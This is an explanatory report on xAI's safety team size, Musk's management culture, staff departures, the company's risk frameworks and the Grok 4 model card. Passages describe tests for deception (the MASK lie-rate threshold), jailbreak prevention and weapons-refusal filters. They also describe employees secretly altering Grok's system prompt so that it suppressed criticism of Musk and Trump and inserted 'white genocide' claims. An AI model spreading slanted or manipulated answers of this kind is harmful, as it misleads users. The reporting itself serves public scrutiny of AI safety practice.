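# Safety staffing, workplace culture and departures at xAI

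## xAI's workforce, owners and safety duties

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 with eleven researchers and engineers. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that people reach through its own app or through X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022, when its name was still Twitter. xAI works on frontier models, the most capable AI systems that anyone can currently build. Developers at that level test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and they need staff to run the tests and act on the results. Since early 2025 reporters, former employees and outside evaluators have published a good deal about who does this work at xAI, how the company manages its people and why many of them have left.

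### Owners

Musk has run the business from the start, but its ownership and name have changed. The dates of the two mergers come from *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

- **March 2023:** Musk founds xAI. Observer (2026) describes the first recruits as veterans of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Tesla.
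- **28 March 2025:** xAI takes over X, in a deal that values the two together at $113 billion.
- **2 February 2026:** SpaceX buys xAI, X included, and makes it a wholly owned subsidiary.
- **6 May 2026:** Musk announces that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, as Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) reported.
- **12 June 2026:** SpaceX sells shares to the public for the first time, and the AI business becomes part of a listed company.

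The company did not officially adopt the SpaceXAI brand until 6 July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). In October it changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence, which The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence* linked to President Trump's wish to replace the word "artificial" with "super".

Musk was on both sides of each merger, and the share sale left him in charge. SpaceX estimated in its prospectus that he would hold about 82.4% of the votes afterwards, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. He can therefore choose the board, and SpaceX told investors that it would use the exemptions from some governance rules that Nasdaq allows companies with a controlling shareholder. In practice, Musk would decide whether a safety team had the power to hold back a model, and he could later remove that power.

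### The workforce in 2025

In September 2025 xAI's staff fell into three groups, according to Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month*. Engineers worked in Palo Alto, California. A second group ran the data centres in Tennessee, where the company trains its models. The largest group, the Human Data team, worked mostly from home. Most of its members were data annotators, who write, rate and label the material that a chatbot learns from. xAI calls them AI tutors.

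The exact size of xAI's workforce is hard to establish. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* put the whole company at about 1,000 workers in February 2025, with plans to hire thousands more. By early September, its internal Slack workspace had more than 1,500 members, before xAI laid off over 500 tutors that month. However, Slack membership is not the same as the number of employees, and some tutors worked on international contracts through outside agencies. Public figures became less useful after SpaceX bought xAI. SpaceX reported over 22,000 full-time employees worldwide at the end of March 2026 but did not state how many worked on AI or on AI safety.

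Until the September layoffs, xAI had two kinds of tutors. Generalists moved between projects, from reviewing video, audio and long pieces of writing to adjusting Grok's personality, while specialists kept to one field such as finance or law. Davis (2025), in *Elon Musk's xAI Is Reportedly Set to Hire Thousands of 'AI Tutors'*, found five tutor roles on the company's website, most of them remote, full-time and limited to six months, at $35 to $65 an hour. According to xAI's *AI Tutor*, an advertisement for generalists, the work includes gathering or supplying data such as text and voice. xAI's *Medicine Tutor* also lists video. In the humanities version of xAI's *AI Tutor*, the specialist checks Grok's answers for factual mistakes, hidden assumptions and ideological slant, and writes model answers for it to learn from.

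Business Insider obtained the document that xAI used to teach new tutors how to rate answers. It lists ten principles, including "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge", and applies them to sample answers. In one sample, Grok was asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok said yes, defined racism as prejudice or discrimination against people because of their racial or ethnic group, and noted that this can happen to anyone. It then added a paragraph, beginning with "However", which said that racism is often systemic and that its impact on white people may differ from its impact on marginalised groups. xAI objected that this paragraph gave a subjective view without evidence, and that the word "however" undermined what should have stayed "a hard yes". It rated the answer "A violation of our principles". xAI gave its top rating, "a shining example of what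 Grok should be", to an answer in which Grok gave the history of the American "one-drop rule" and called the rule antiquated.

A tutor does the same with new answers, reading the question and the reply and rating the reply against the principles. xAI uses the ratings in training so that Grok learns to give answers that score well. Tutors judged images in a similar way on a project named Aurora, where they looked at eight generated pictures for each request and picked at least two that matched it best.

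The people who applied the principles disagree about whether they are neutral. Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to strongly favour right-wing beliefs, while a colleague with earlier experience in the industry called it "very normal work". The tutors shape what Grok will and will not say, and part of their job is close to safety work, since the same document requires them to flag anything that might enable illegal activity, including the sexualisation of children. Business Insider does not describe them as having any part in deciding when a model is released.

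### What a safety team is for

An AI safety team is involved in that decision and the testing behind it. It tries to prevent serious harm from the models themselves, and is separate from the X safety teams, which police what users post on the social network. At a frontier company, AI safety work has four main parts.

The first is testing for dangerous abilities. In its current safety policy, xAI (2026) names four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The methods it lists include question sets and practical tasks, as well as red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model improves what people can do. For loss of control, xAI describes watching models act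 in sealed test environments and measuring how prone they are to deceive or flatter the user.

Much of the work of training a model to refuse harmful requests happens in post-training, the stage after its first large training run, when developers shape its behaviour. xAI says it trains the model to recognise and decline harmful requests, repeats the basic refusal policy in the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message), and runs filters on questions about weapons of mass destruction. The company also says its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data". If so, there is less to teach, but the claim does not cover users who try to trick a model past its refusals, which xAI treats as a leading concern that needs continual testing.

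Someone then has to review the release by comparing the test results with limits set in advance and judging whether the safeguards are good enough. The last part is the model card, a published report on what a model can do, how the developer tested it and which safeguards it has. A card is less informative if the released model differs from the one it describes. Google DeepMind acknowledged in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's regular grading of AI companies, that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the safety tests and had not mentioned them in the summary card.

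Some companies give their safety staff broader duties. At Anthropic, these also include responding to safety incidents and protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model, from theft. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI listed subteams for dangerous-capability tests, oversight and research into how models reason, among others. The survey also asked each company how many technical people worked on its safety teams. Among the published answers, only the one from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gives a number, "10+". There is therefore no good public benchmark for the size of xAI's safety team, which outsiders have generally judged to be small.

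### Staff and the power to delay

A company can employ people for all four tasks without giving them the power to delay a launch. Suppose testers find, a week before the planned date, that a model gives usable help with an attack on a power grid. If their report is only advice, an executive may read it and launch on time. If company rules require a model to pass the test before release, the launch has to wait unless the executive can waive the rule. Headcount is not evidence of which arrangement is in force.

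xAI is not unusual in leaving this unsettled. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. Its verdict on xAI was harsher. The institute's seven reviewers gave the company an F and placed it seventh of nine, down from fourth, and the report found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and no procedure that tied a breached limit to a decision about release.

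The panel based the first of those findings on public material, because xAI was not among the five companies that returned the institute's questionnaire. The lack of evidence could mean that xAI had no team or that it kept the information private. xAI did have some safety staff, since Observer names the cofounder Jimmy Ba as head of AI safety until February 2026 and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as an outside adviser.

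The finding about procedure is better supported, because xAI publishes its policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists xAI among twelve developers that have published one. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) set out limits and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits it to little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with setting numerical limits but criticized it for not specifying what would happen when a model crossed one. On 31 December xAI (2025) issued a new version, which it said complied with California's frontier AI transparency law.

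The version of 30 June 2026 goes further by making evaluations "a precondition for release" and committing xAI to proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". This answers part of the institute's criticism, but the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its F does not reflect the change. xAI does not specify who decides whether the risks are acceptable. It assigns "risk owners" to watch for incidents and reduce the risks in their charge, but its short section on governance identifies no person or committee with the authority to stop a launch. A safety employee who objects to a release date therefore cannot tell from it who could act on the objection.

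### What the evidence can bear

Policies like these are good evidence of what xAI has promised, but learning what happened inside the company requires other sources, which vary in strength.

Internal documents are the closest thing to a statement from xAI itself. The tutors' rating guide shows what xAI told new tutors to reward and penalise, and current employees confirmed that it was still in use in early 2025. It does not show how closely tutors followed it or how much Grok changed as a result.

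Much of the rest comes from unnamed sources. For its article on Grok's training, Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees who feared professional reprisals, and it confirmed their identities. Such sources are most reliable about what they saw or received, such as a message or a figure on a screen, especially when several of them agree. They are less reliable about motive. One tutor's description of the project as training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT" was an interpretation, and the colleague who found the work normal had seen the same instructions. People with a grievance may also be more willing to talk to a reporter.

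People are accountable for statements they make under their own names, but those statements can still be incomplete. When Ba left in February 2026, he wrote that he was proud of the team and would stay close to it as a friend. The next day Musk wrote that reorganising the company had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". It is unclear from the two posts whose decision Ba's departure was.

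A court complaint gives one side's case, often in more detail than any news story, and it may quote previously unpublished messages. Each claim in it remains an allegation until a judge or jury has weighed the evidence or the company has admitted the point. The one employee lawsuit that bears directly on safety work at xAI is still pending.

Company filings are reliable on matters such as merger dates and voting shares, because securities law penalises false statements to investors, but they can omit important information. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reported that SOC Investment Group, an investor organisation, had complained to the regulator about SpaceX's amended prospectus. The group said it left out the departure of most of xAI's cofounders between February and late March 2026, and Musk's remark that xAI was "being rebuilt from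 the foundations up".

xAI itself seldom fills these gaps. It did not respond to Business Insider's questions about the tutors' training in February 2025 or about the layoffs that September. Even on its own change of name in October 2026, it gave no immediate reply to a request for comment, according to Khaleej Times' *Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI after Trump's 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The company's version of a disputed event is therefore often missing from the public record, and its silence is no admission that the other version is right.

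## Working hours, deadlines and dissent under Musk's management

xAI rarely comments on its treatment of staff, but Musk has often told employees in writing how he expects them to work. The best-known example dates from four months before he founded xAI. At 2 a.m. on 16 November 2022, less than three weeks after he bought Twitter, he emailed everyone who still worked there and told them to be "extremely hardcore". He used the same phrase at xAI a year later.

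### The email to Twitter's staff

Twitter employees who wanted to stay had until 5 p.m. New York time the next day to complete an online form pledging to work long hours at "high intensity". Anyone who didn't would lose their job and get three months' severance pay, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Tells Staff Accept 'Hardcore' Twitter or Leave in Email* (2022). Musk said that for those who signed, "only exceptional performance will constitute a passing grade."

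In a message to Twitter staff seen by The Irish Times (2022), Musk promised a "much more engineering-driven" company. Designers and product managers would still be important and would report to him, but people who wrote great code would make up most of the staff and have the most influence. He left unclear how much influence would remain for the employees who wrote Twitter's rules on abuse or judged whether posts broke them.

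Staff had good reason to take the deadline seriously. Twitter had laid off half its workforce earlier that month, and Fortune (2022) noted that it had also fired employees who openly criticised Musk.

### Cuts to Twitter's safety staff

The best count of the change in Twitter's safety staff comes from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. In June 2023 it used its legal powers to make X Corp., Twitter's owner, answer questions about online hate. One question was how many people worked on "trust and safety", the industry's term for dealing with abusive or illegal posts, before and after Musk's takeover. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives the company's answers.

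| Twitter staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Content moderators, employees | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators, contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Musk had promised the most influence to people who wrote code, yet the number of safety engineers fell by a larger share than any other group in the table, while the number of contract moderators fell by the smallest. A company with few safety engineers can still remove posts by hand, but it will struggle to build and repair the tools that find them automatically. X Corp. told eSafety that it had no such tool for hateful conduct in direct messages and relied on users to report it. After the takeover, its median response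 time to those reports rose from 16 hours to 28, and its median for reports about public tweets rose from 10 hours to 12.

The cuts may not explain the whole delay. Users' reports of hateful conduct also rose after the takeover, from roughly 3,100 a day to 3,800, based on totals X Corp. supplied. Some weaknesses also predated Musk's ownership, since Twitter had no staff who worked only on hateful conduct at any time in the period eSafety asked about. Under Musk, however, Twitter disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers, in December 2022 and did not replace it.

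X Corp. gave these figures under a legal order, which makes them stronger evidence than most published reporting on Musk's companies. However, eSafety ruled that X Corp. had failed to comply with the notice and had supplied some of the missing information only after the deadline. The figures also cannot show how many employees left because of the email, since they span seven months and combine people whom Twitter laid off, people who refused the pledge and people who left later for other reasons. xAI took over what remained of these teams when it bought X in March 2025, almost two years after the figures end.

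### The Tesla precedent

Musk managed this way long before he owned Twitter. For *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk* (Business Insider), Kay (2026) interviewed an engineer who worked at Tesla around the time of its 2010 initial public offering. The engineer recalled that Musk stopped by people's desks every week and asked them to explain their work. "If he thought you were full of shit, you were out," the engineer said. On the day of the offering, staff flew out to celebrate, watched Musk open a bottle of champagne, flew back to California and worked that night.

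This is one unnamed person's memory of events some sixteen years earlier. Turnover at the top of Tesla is easier to confirm. Kay recounts that Musk ousted Martin Eberhard, a cofounder and former chief executive, in 2008, and that another cofounder, Marc Tarpenning, soon left too. Tesla went through two more chief executives before Musk took the job. Musk has compared the upheaval at xAI, which he said "was not built right first time around", to his remaking of Tesla.

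### Hours and deadlines at xAI

At 1:30 a.m. on 3 November 2023, Musk texted xAI's group chat that the team would need to go "extremely hardcore" for 36 hours. After leaving the company, cofounder Toby Pohlen described what followed in a post on X, which Business Insider covered in *xAI founding member describes 'grind' to get first Grok model out* (2026). He wrote that xAI started with only a partly fine-tuned model and a "half-baked" user interface. The team divided the tasks and worked until the following evening, when the company announced Grok publicly.

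Pohlen told the story to praise his colleagues, but it also shows how short a deadline Musk was willing to set for a first release. It would be hard to test a model for dangerous abilities, fix what the tests find and write up the results in a day and a half while also building the product. Business Insider's summary of the post mentions no safety testing, though xAI may still have done some, and the first Grok was far weaker than the models that now raise worries about weapons or cyberattacks.

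Later accounts suggest that such sprints became common. Business Insider reported in the same article that employees described 36-hour shifts and bets on speed with a Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, as the prize. It also mentioned the many jokes on X about staff sleeping in tents at the office, though these are poor evidence of how often anyone stayed overnight.

Vahid Kazemi's account is firmer because he gave it under his own name and described his own hours. Kazemi, who worked on models that handle audio and other media, resigned a week before SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI. He told NBC News (*Musk addresses wave of departures from xAI*) that he had worked around 12 hours a day and that "they take all your time, including the holidays and the weekends". Mike Liberatore, xAI's finance chief for three months in 2025, and the cofounder Greg Yang have also described the strain. Yang linked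 the onset of his Lyme disease symptoms to overwork.

The pressure seems to have grown as Musk became more closely involved. A 2026 Business Insider investigation, excerpted in Briefly's *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup*, reported that he had spent the previous six months running a huge group chat that was active at all hours, ordering product changes, moving engineers between projects and cutting staff on important teams. He also set up "war rooms", in which a team works intensively on one urgent problem. Several current and former employees said his involvement had changed how the company worked. Leaders had narrower roles, projects changed quickly, and one person described a constant "fire drill". In February 2026, TechCentral.ie's *Void of tech talent at Elon Musk’s xAI* reported that some employees thought his demands were unreasonable.

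For safety staff, the narrower roles may matter more than the hours. A tester who finds a problem usually takes it to the person who runs the product, who can delay a launch or assign engineers to fix it. If Musk makes those decisions himself in a chat with hundreds of people, the tester has to persuade him in front of them while he is also dealing with other work.

### Long hours elsewhere in the industry

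Other AI and technology workers also keep long hours. Silicon Valley has borrowed the term "996" from China for a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, or 72 hours a week. Business Insider noted that critics accuse people who work this way of showing off, and Pohlen's post similarly advised readers never to "work late to be seen". Finviz's *Engineer Describes 19-Hour Workday at Elon Musk's xAI in Viral Post* described debate about long hours as common across the technology sector and cited a Microsoft survey in which one in three employees said the pace of work had become impossible to keep up with.

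A 12-hour day is therefore weak evidence of anything peculiar to xAI. Kazemi's schedule would exceed 996 only in weeks when he worked seven days. Anecdotes cannot settle whether xAI's engineers work longer than those at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, because people post about unusual days, such as a 19-hour one, and rarely about ordinary ones. A fair comparison would need hours recorded in the same way at each company, for similar jobs, over months that included both a product launch and a quiet period.

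Employees who work the same long hours at different companies may not feel equally free to stop. An engineer who stays late because a result is exciting can stop when tired, but one who has seen colleagues dismissed at short notice may feel unable to. Musk's habit of demanding written proof of work is as relevant to this comparison as the hours are.

### Accounting for work and for chips

In September 2025 Musk gave xAI's staff 48 hours to send him a one-page summary of what they had done in the past four weeks and what they planned for the next four. The order came in the middle of mass layoffs among the company's data annotators. Al Bayan's *إيلون ماسك يختبر موظفيه ببريد عاجل!*, an Arabic-language report that draws on CNN, traced the habit through Musk's other roles:

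- **Twitter, 2022:** he asked programmers to print out code they had written, and later told them to destroy the printouts.
- **X, August 2024:** he asked employees to summarise their contributions, which the company would use to decide awards of shares and options.
- **US government, 2025:** while he was an adviser, federal workers received emails asking for weekly lists of achievements. Musk said he would treat silence as resignation, as he had at Twitter. The government dropped the scheme after agencies with sensitive work told their staff not to reply.

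A one-page summary is a modest request and can help an owner find people whose managers have overlooked them, but it favours work that is easy to describe as an achievement. An engineer can write that a new feature shipped. A safety tester may have spent the month confirming that a model does not help with a cyberattack, or arguing that a launch should wait, which a hurried reader would not see as progress. xAI tracked its tutors differently, using Hubstaff, a monitoring program it introduced in July 2025.

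In 2026 Musk also began scrutinizing engineers' use of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. By then SpaceXAI was renting much of its computing capacity to competitors. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that in August Musk had renamed a chat with hundreds of engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He warned them that they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs and asked them to justify the computing power they used.

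The rental business gives this demand a financial logic. Renting computing power to Anthropic and Google brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, and the New York Times put the value of Anthropic's deal at about $3.1 billion a month. The company cannot rent out chips that SpaceXAI's own engineers are using, and Musk reportedly ranked revenue per GPU above scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's ability. Safety tests, such as red teaming and tests for dangerous abilities, do poorly by that measure because they use chips and bring in no money directly, though they may prevent a serious failure later. IBTimes UK does not report whether Musk applies the rule to chips used for safety.

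### Dissent

SpaceX set an early precedent for how Musk's companies respond to criticism from staff. In June 2022 a group of employees wrote a letter calling Musk an embarrassment and asking the company to distance itself from his personal brand, hold all its leaders responsible for making it a good place to work, and respond consistently to unacceptable behaviour. SpaceX dismissed at least five people over the letter, according to Deník N's *SpaceX vyhodil zaměstnance, kteří kritizovali Elona Muska*, a Czech report based on the Guardian. Management confirmed the dismissals and the reason, though not the number, and few of the later cases have been confirmed in this way.

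The clearest case at xAI is Benjamin De Kraker, who worked on the Human Data team. On 8 February 2025 he posted on X his ranking of AI models for writing code. He tied three OpenAI models for first and put Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, just below them, marked "expected, tbd". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came next, and Grok 2 was further down. Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to* (2025), drawing largely on De Kraker's words, reported that xAI told him to delete the post or be fired, on the grounds that he had acknowledged that Grok 3 existed, and that he refused and resigned.

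The stated reason, secrecy, is hard to believe because Musk had mentioned Grok 3 on X more than a month earlier, as Futurism's *Poster's Paradise* pointed out, and xAI had written about it on its own blog. De Kraker asked in his post whether the company was angry that he had not ranked Grok 3 higher, and answered "Maybe" and then "Probably". The story rests on his account of a private demand, without xAI's side. Musk replied to his resignation post with "That's weird", which suggests surprise but does not show who made the demand or whether Musk had known of it.

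De Kraker's post was not about safety, but xAI's response matters to anyone who might want to speak publicly about safety. If an employee could lose their job for guessing about an announced model, warning about that model's test results would be far riskier.

Another departure is harder to interpret. In a long podcast interview about xAI in January 2026, an engineer named Sulaiman Ghori said the company had sped up construction of a data centre by using temporary licences meant for carnivals. He left within days. Business Insider's *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk from the engineer* found no evidence that the interview had caused his departure, and Ghori, xAI and Musk all declined to explain it or did not reply. Wayt and Holmes, in *How xAI Plans to Automate White-Collar Workers*, say only that he left shortly after the podcast came out. The timing suggests a connection, but he may have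 already decided to leave and so felt free to talk.

Some former employees say that staff learned to keep quiet. One told The Verge, a technology news site, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants", as Tangermann recounted in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*. Theo Wayt, a reporter at The Information, wrote in February 2026 that when Musk focuses on a problem, he usually fires people or makes them miserable enough to quit. Both are general judgments, the first from someone who had recently left. They fit the SpaceX and De Kraker cases but don't show how many xAI employees kept a concern to themselves.

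### Speed and its costs

Some employees chose this way of working and liked it. The engineer with the 19-hour day wrote that he had "never felt more alive". On his first day that January, he was still working with teammates at 9 p.m. and praised the office's "high energy and intensity". Storyboard18's *Inside xAI* (2025) profiled another engineer, a doctoral student named Jiang who had worked at Google. He described his xAI colleagues as "the most talented people on the planet". When Musk announced in February 2026 that SpaceX would buy xAI, engineers in the Palo Alto office cheered.

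Pohlen made the fullest argument for the style. He believed that a small, skilled team with a clear goal and a clear way to reach it could beat much larger companies, and he called a hardcore engineering culture one of the best ways to speed up real progress. He was also looking forward to sleeping more than eight hours, but his opinion carries more weight than a new recruit's because he had been at the company from the beginning and praised it after leaving.

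The condition that Pohlen attached to this defence weakens it. In November 2023 his team had one product to launch and knew what had to be done. The employees who spoke to Business Insider in 2026 described projects that changed quickly and teams that moved from one emergency to the next. Late work on such projects can be wasted, since Musk may drop them the following week.

Speed did not put xAI ahead of its rivals. A former employee told The Verge that the company was "iterating really fast" but never made a leap beyond what OpenAI or Anthropic had released. Another said it took almost no risks on new ideas. Both had left and may have wanted to justify leaving, but Musk came close to agreeing in August 2026, when he put "we can't compete" in the name of his engineers' chat. This does not show that the long hours caused the problem, because xAI also started years after OpenAI and Google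 and had lost Musk's co-founders by then.

Tesla is the strongest precedent in Musk's favour, since the company survived years of pressure and turnover to become the most valuable carmaker in the world. xAI may not be able to repeat this because, according to Kay's article, its engineers can find similar work at several other laboratories, whereas Tesla had few competitors in electric cars. Franco Granda, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, told Kay that people might look at Musk's record and conclude that his methods work, but doubted that an AI company could sustain them. An xAI employee who objects to a launch can resign and start elsewhere within weeks. If the most cautious people do so, the company will hear fewer objections to the next launch.

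## The AI safety team in 2025: size, remit and authority

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin (The Washington Post, February 2026), reported this and noted that dozens of people did similar work at OpenAI and other rivals. The xAI figure is well supported, but it excludes some people whose work affected Grok's safety.

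### Evidence for the figure

The Post interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and people who knew Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Dodds's *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* put the number of unnamed former employees at seven or more. Two of the Post's sources gave the size of the safety team, but the Post did not say whether either had worked on it. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

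xAI had already given a similar number itself. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to list their technical safety teams and count the full-time staff on each. In the answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, xAI listed an "AI Safety Engineer" team of three and a "Product Safety" team of one. The company had no obvious reason to understate its safety staff to an organisation that was about to grade it.

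The comparison with rivals is less certain, because the Post gave no headcount for any other company. In the same survey, OpenAI said only that it had multiple safety teams, and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) refused to answer, citing confidentiality. "Dozens" is plausible for OpenAI, but nobody can calculate an exact ratio from public figures.

*Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder*, a news report from February 2026, put xAI's workforce at 1,200 in March 2025, including 900 AI tutors. Four safety employees would be a little over 1% of the remaining staff of about 300, some of whom worked mainly on X.

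In July 2025, an xAI employee posted on X that the safety team "urgently need strong engineers/researchers", according to Field's Verge column *Under Musk, the Grok disaster was inevitable*. When someone replied "xAI does safety?", the employee answered that xAI was "working on it".

### The team's work and the people outside it

The Post described the team's job as preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. xAI told the institute that its three safety engineers did fundamental research and also improved existing models. This included preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse) and building classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests). If the engineers also handled release reviews and model cards, they had little room to specialise.

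The Post's figure excludes xAI's post-training engineers, for whom safety was only part of the job, and any tutors who did red teaming. It also excludes X's own safety teams, which were far larger even after Musk's cuts.

Two people told the Post that X's safety teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact when they had concerns about Grok. Including X's moderators in the total would exaggerate xAI's capacity, because they need xAI engineers to fix any faults they find in Grok.

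xAI also relied on outside specialists. In its August 2025 framework, xAI wrote that experts at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the research institute RAND, the US standards agency NIST and EBRC, an engineering biology consortium, had helped it identify the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which Grok should withhold help. SecureBio also worked with xAI on a set of test questions. Such help lets a small team draw on expertise it lacks, but the outsiders do not work on the model day to day.

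### Leaders and advisers

Jimmy Ba, a cofounder and University of Toronto professor, was the most senior person responsible for AI safety. According to Observer, his research also played a key part in Grok's development. He was therefore responsible for both improving the model and limiting its dangers.

The next level down is less well documented. The Post wrote that a small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, but did not name them. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit*, published on a little-known website, named Vincent Stark as head of product safety, Norman Mu as head of post-training and reasoning safety, and Alex Chen as head of personality and model behaviour. These roles match those in the Post's report, which makes the names more credible. All three had announced their departures by early December 2025, according to both accounts.

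Mu's title suggests that xAI placed safety inside the group that trained the model. This lets someone who finds a weakness help train it away without asking another department. But the same group has deadlines for improving the model, and the person who reports that it is not ready may also be responsible for getting it ready.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety advised xAI from outside. An adviser can speak more freely than an employee whose job depends on Musk, and in July 2025 Hendrycks disclosed information about Grok 4's testing that xAI had not published. However, xAI's August framework gave advisers no role in release decisions.

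### What xAI published on safety

xAI's safety documents appeared in this order:

- **20 February 2025:** a draft Risk Management Framework, with a promise of an updated version within three months.
- **20 August 2025:** the finished framework, three months after that deadline. xAI published its first model card, for Grok 4, at about the same time.
- **September and November 2025:** model cards for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1, alongside the models.
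- **31 December 2025:** a successor to the framework.

xAI does not name the authors of the frameworks, so the safety team's share of the writing is unknown.

In the February draft, xAI (2025) limited the policy to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover Grok 3, which the company had released that week. Most of the limits were placeholders, such as "X%" with an example beside it.

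The August framework set two concrete limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK. That test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a powerful model will pursue aims its developers do not want. The MASK limit is also lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

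The biology and chemistry safeguards were more substantial. xAI's filters screened conversations for help with five stages of weapons work, from planning an attack to laboratory methods, and returned a short refusal when they detected it. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on the model's basic refusal training, because outside testers had found its models less able at them than a human professional.

Other parts of the August version were weaker than the draft. In February xAI wrote that its safeguards "are adequate only if" Grok's test results fell within the stated limits. In August it removed that sentence and said it would "balance various factors" when deciding on a release. It also changed a promise that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat to "may notify" if it judged this warranted. The draft already allowed xAI to release a model that exceeded a limit if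 the expected benefits outweighed the risks, so neither version would have stopped an executive determined to launch. But a safety employee who wanted to delay a launch could have cited a firmer rule from the draft.

These documents also leave out much of what xAI told the institute in its 2025 survey. The company could return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and had tested this. It did not claim to have a written emergency plan with a named person in charge. It also had no written policy of notifying authorities if tests showed a model to be too dangerous to release, though neither did OpenAI. In a separate set of answers from the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI reported no formal risk-management requirements for using its frontier models inside the company.

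By late 2025 xAI rated its own framework "substantially implemented", according to another Future of Life Institute (2025) document. Earlier in the year the company had described the work as in progress.

### The missing model card for Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card. Eight days later Fortune (2025) was reporting on the missing safety report, and the card did not appear for another five weeks. Field noted that the industry treats such cards as standard.

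According to All Global News' *OpenAI & Anthropic Researchers Criticize XAI Safety Culture*, which reposted a TechCrunch report, Hendrycks said that xAI had run "dangerous capability evaluations" on Grok 4 but had not published the results. Researchers at two rival companies criticised xAI for this. They had a commercial interest in doing so, but Steven Adler, an independent researcher who once led safety work at OpenAI, also argued that governments and the public deserved to see such results.

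For six weeks, people could use the model while outsiders had to trust that it was safe. A shortage of staff or a low priority for the work might explain the delay, but no public evidence settles which. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute advised xAI to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4, which suggests its reviewers saw a problem with the testing as well as the documentation.

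### Three failures of control over Grok

In February, May and July 2025, Grok gave answers that xAI disowned. The safety team worked mainly on weapons and cyberattacks, which none of the three incidents involved, so the incidents are poor evidence of how well the team did its job. They are more useful for judging whether anyone at xAI reviewed changes to Grok, which had millions of users, and had the authority to reject them.

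In February 2025, users on X noticed a new line in Grok's public system prompt that instructed it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that Igor Babuschkin, the cofounder who led engineering, blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". By his account, one employee could change Grok's answers for all users without a colleague's approval.

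xAI removed the line once users complained. Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved and that "the system is working as it should", because the open prompt had let people find the fault. This is a real advantage over companies that keep their prompts secret. But it depends on someone outside noticing, and it cannot catch a change in the training data, which leaves no line for users to read. Babuschkin's explanation also put the blame on a new recruit's attitude, when a rule requiring a second person's approval would have stopped the change whatever the recruit believed.

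Early on 14 May, someone at xAI changed the prompt for the Grok account that replies to users on X. Grok then started to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that the change was unauthorised and that the person responsible had got around its existing review of prompt changes, so a single employee could apparently bypass that review. xAI did not name the person.

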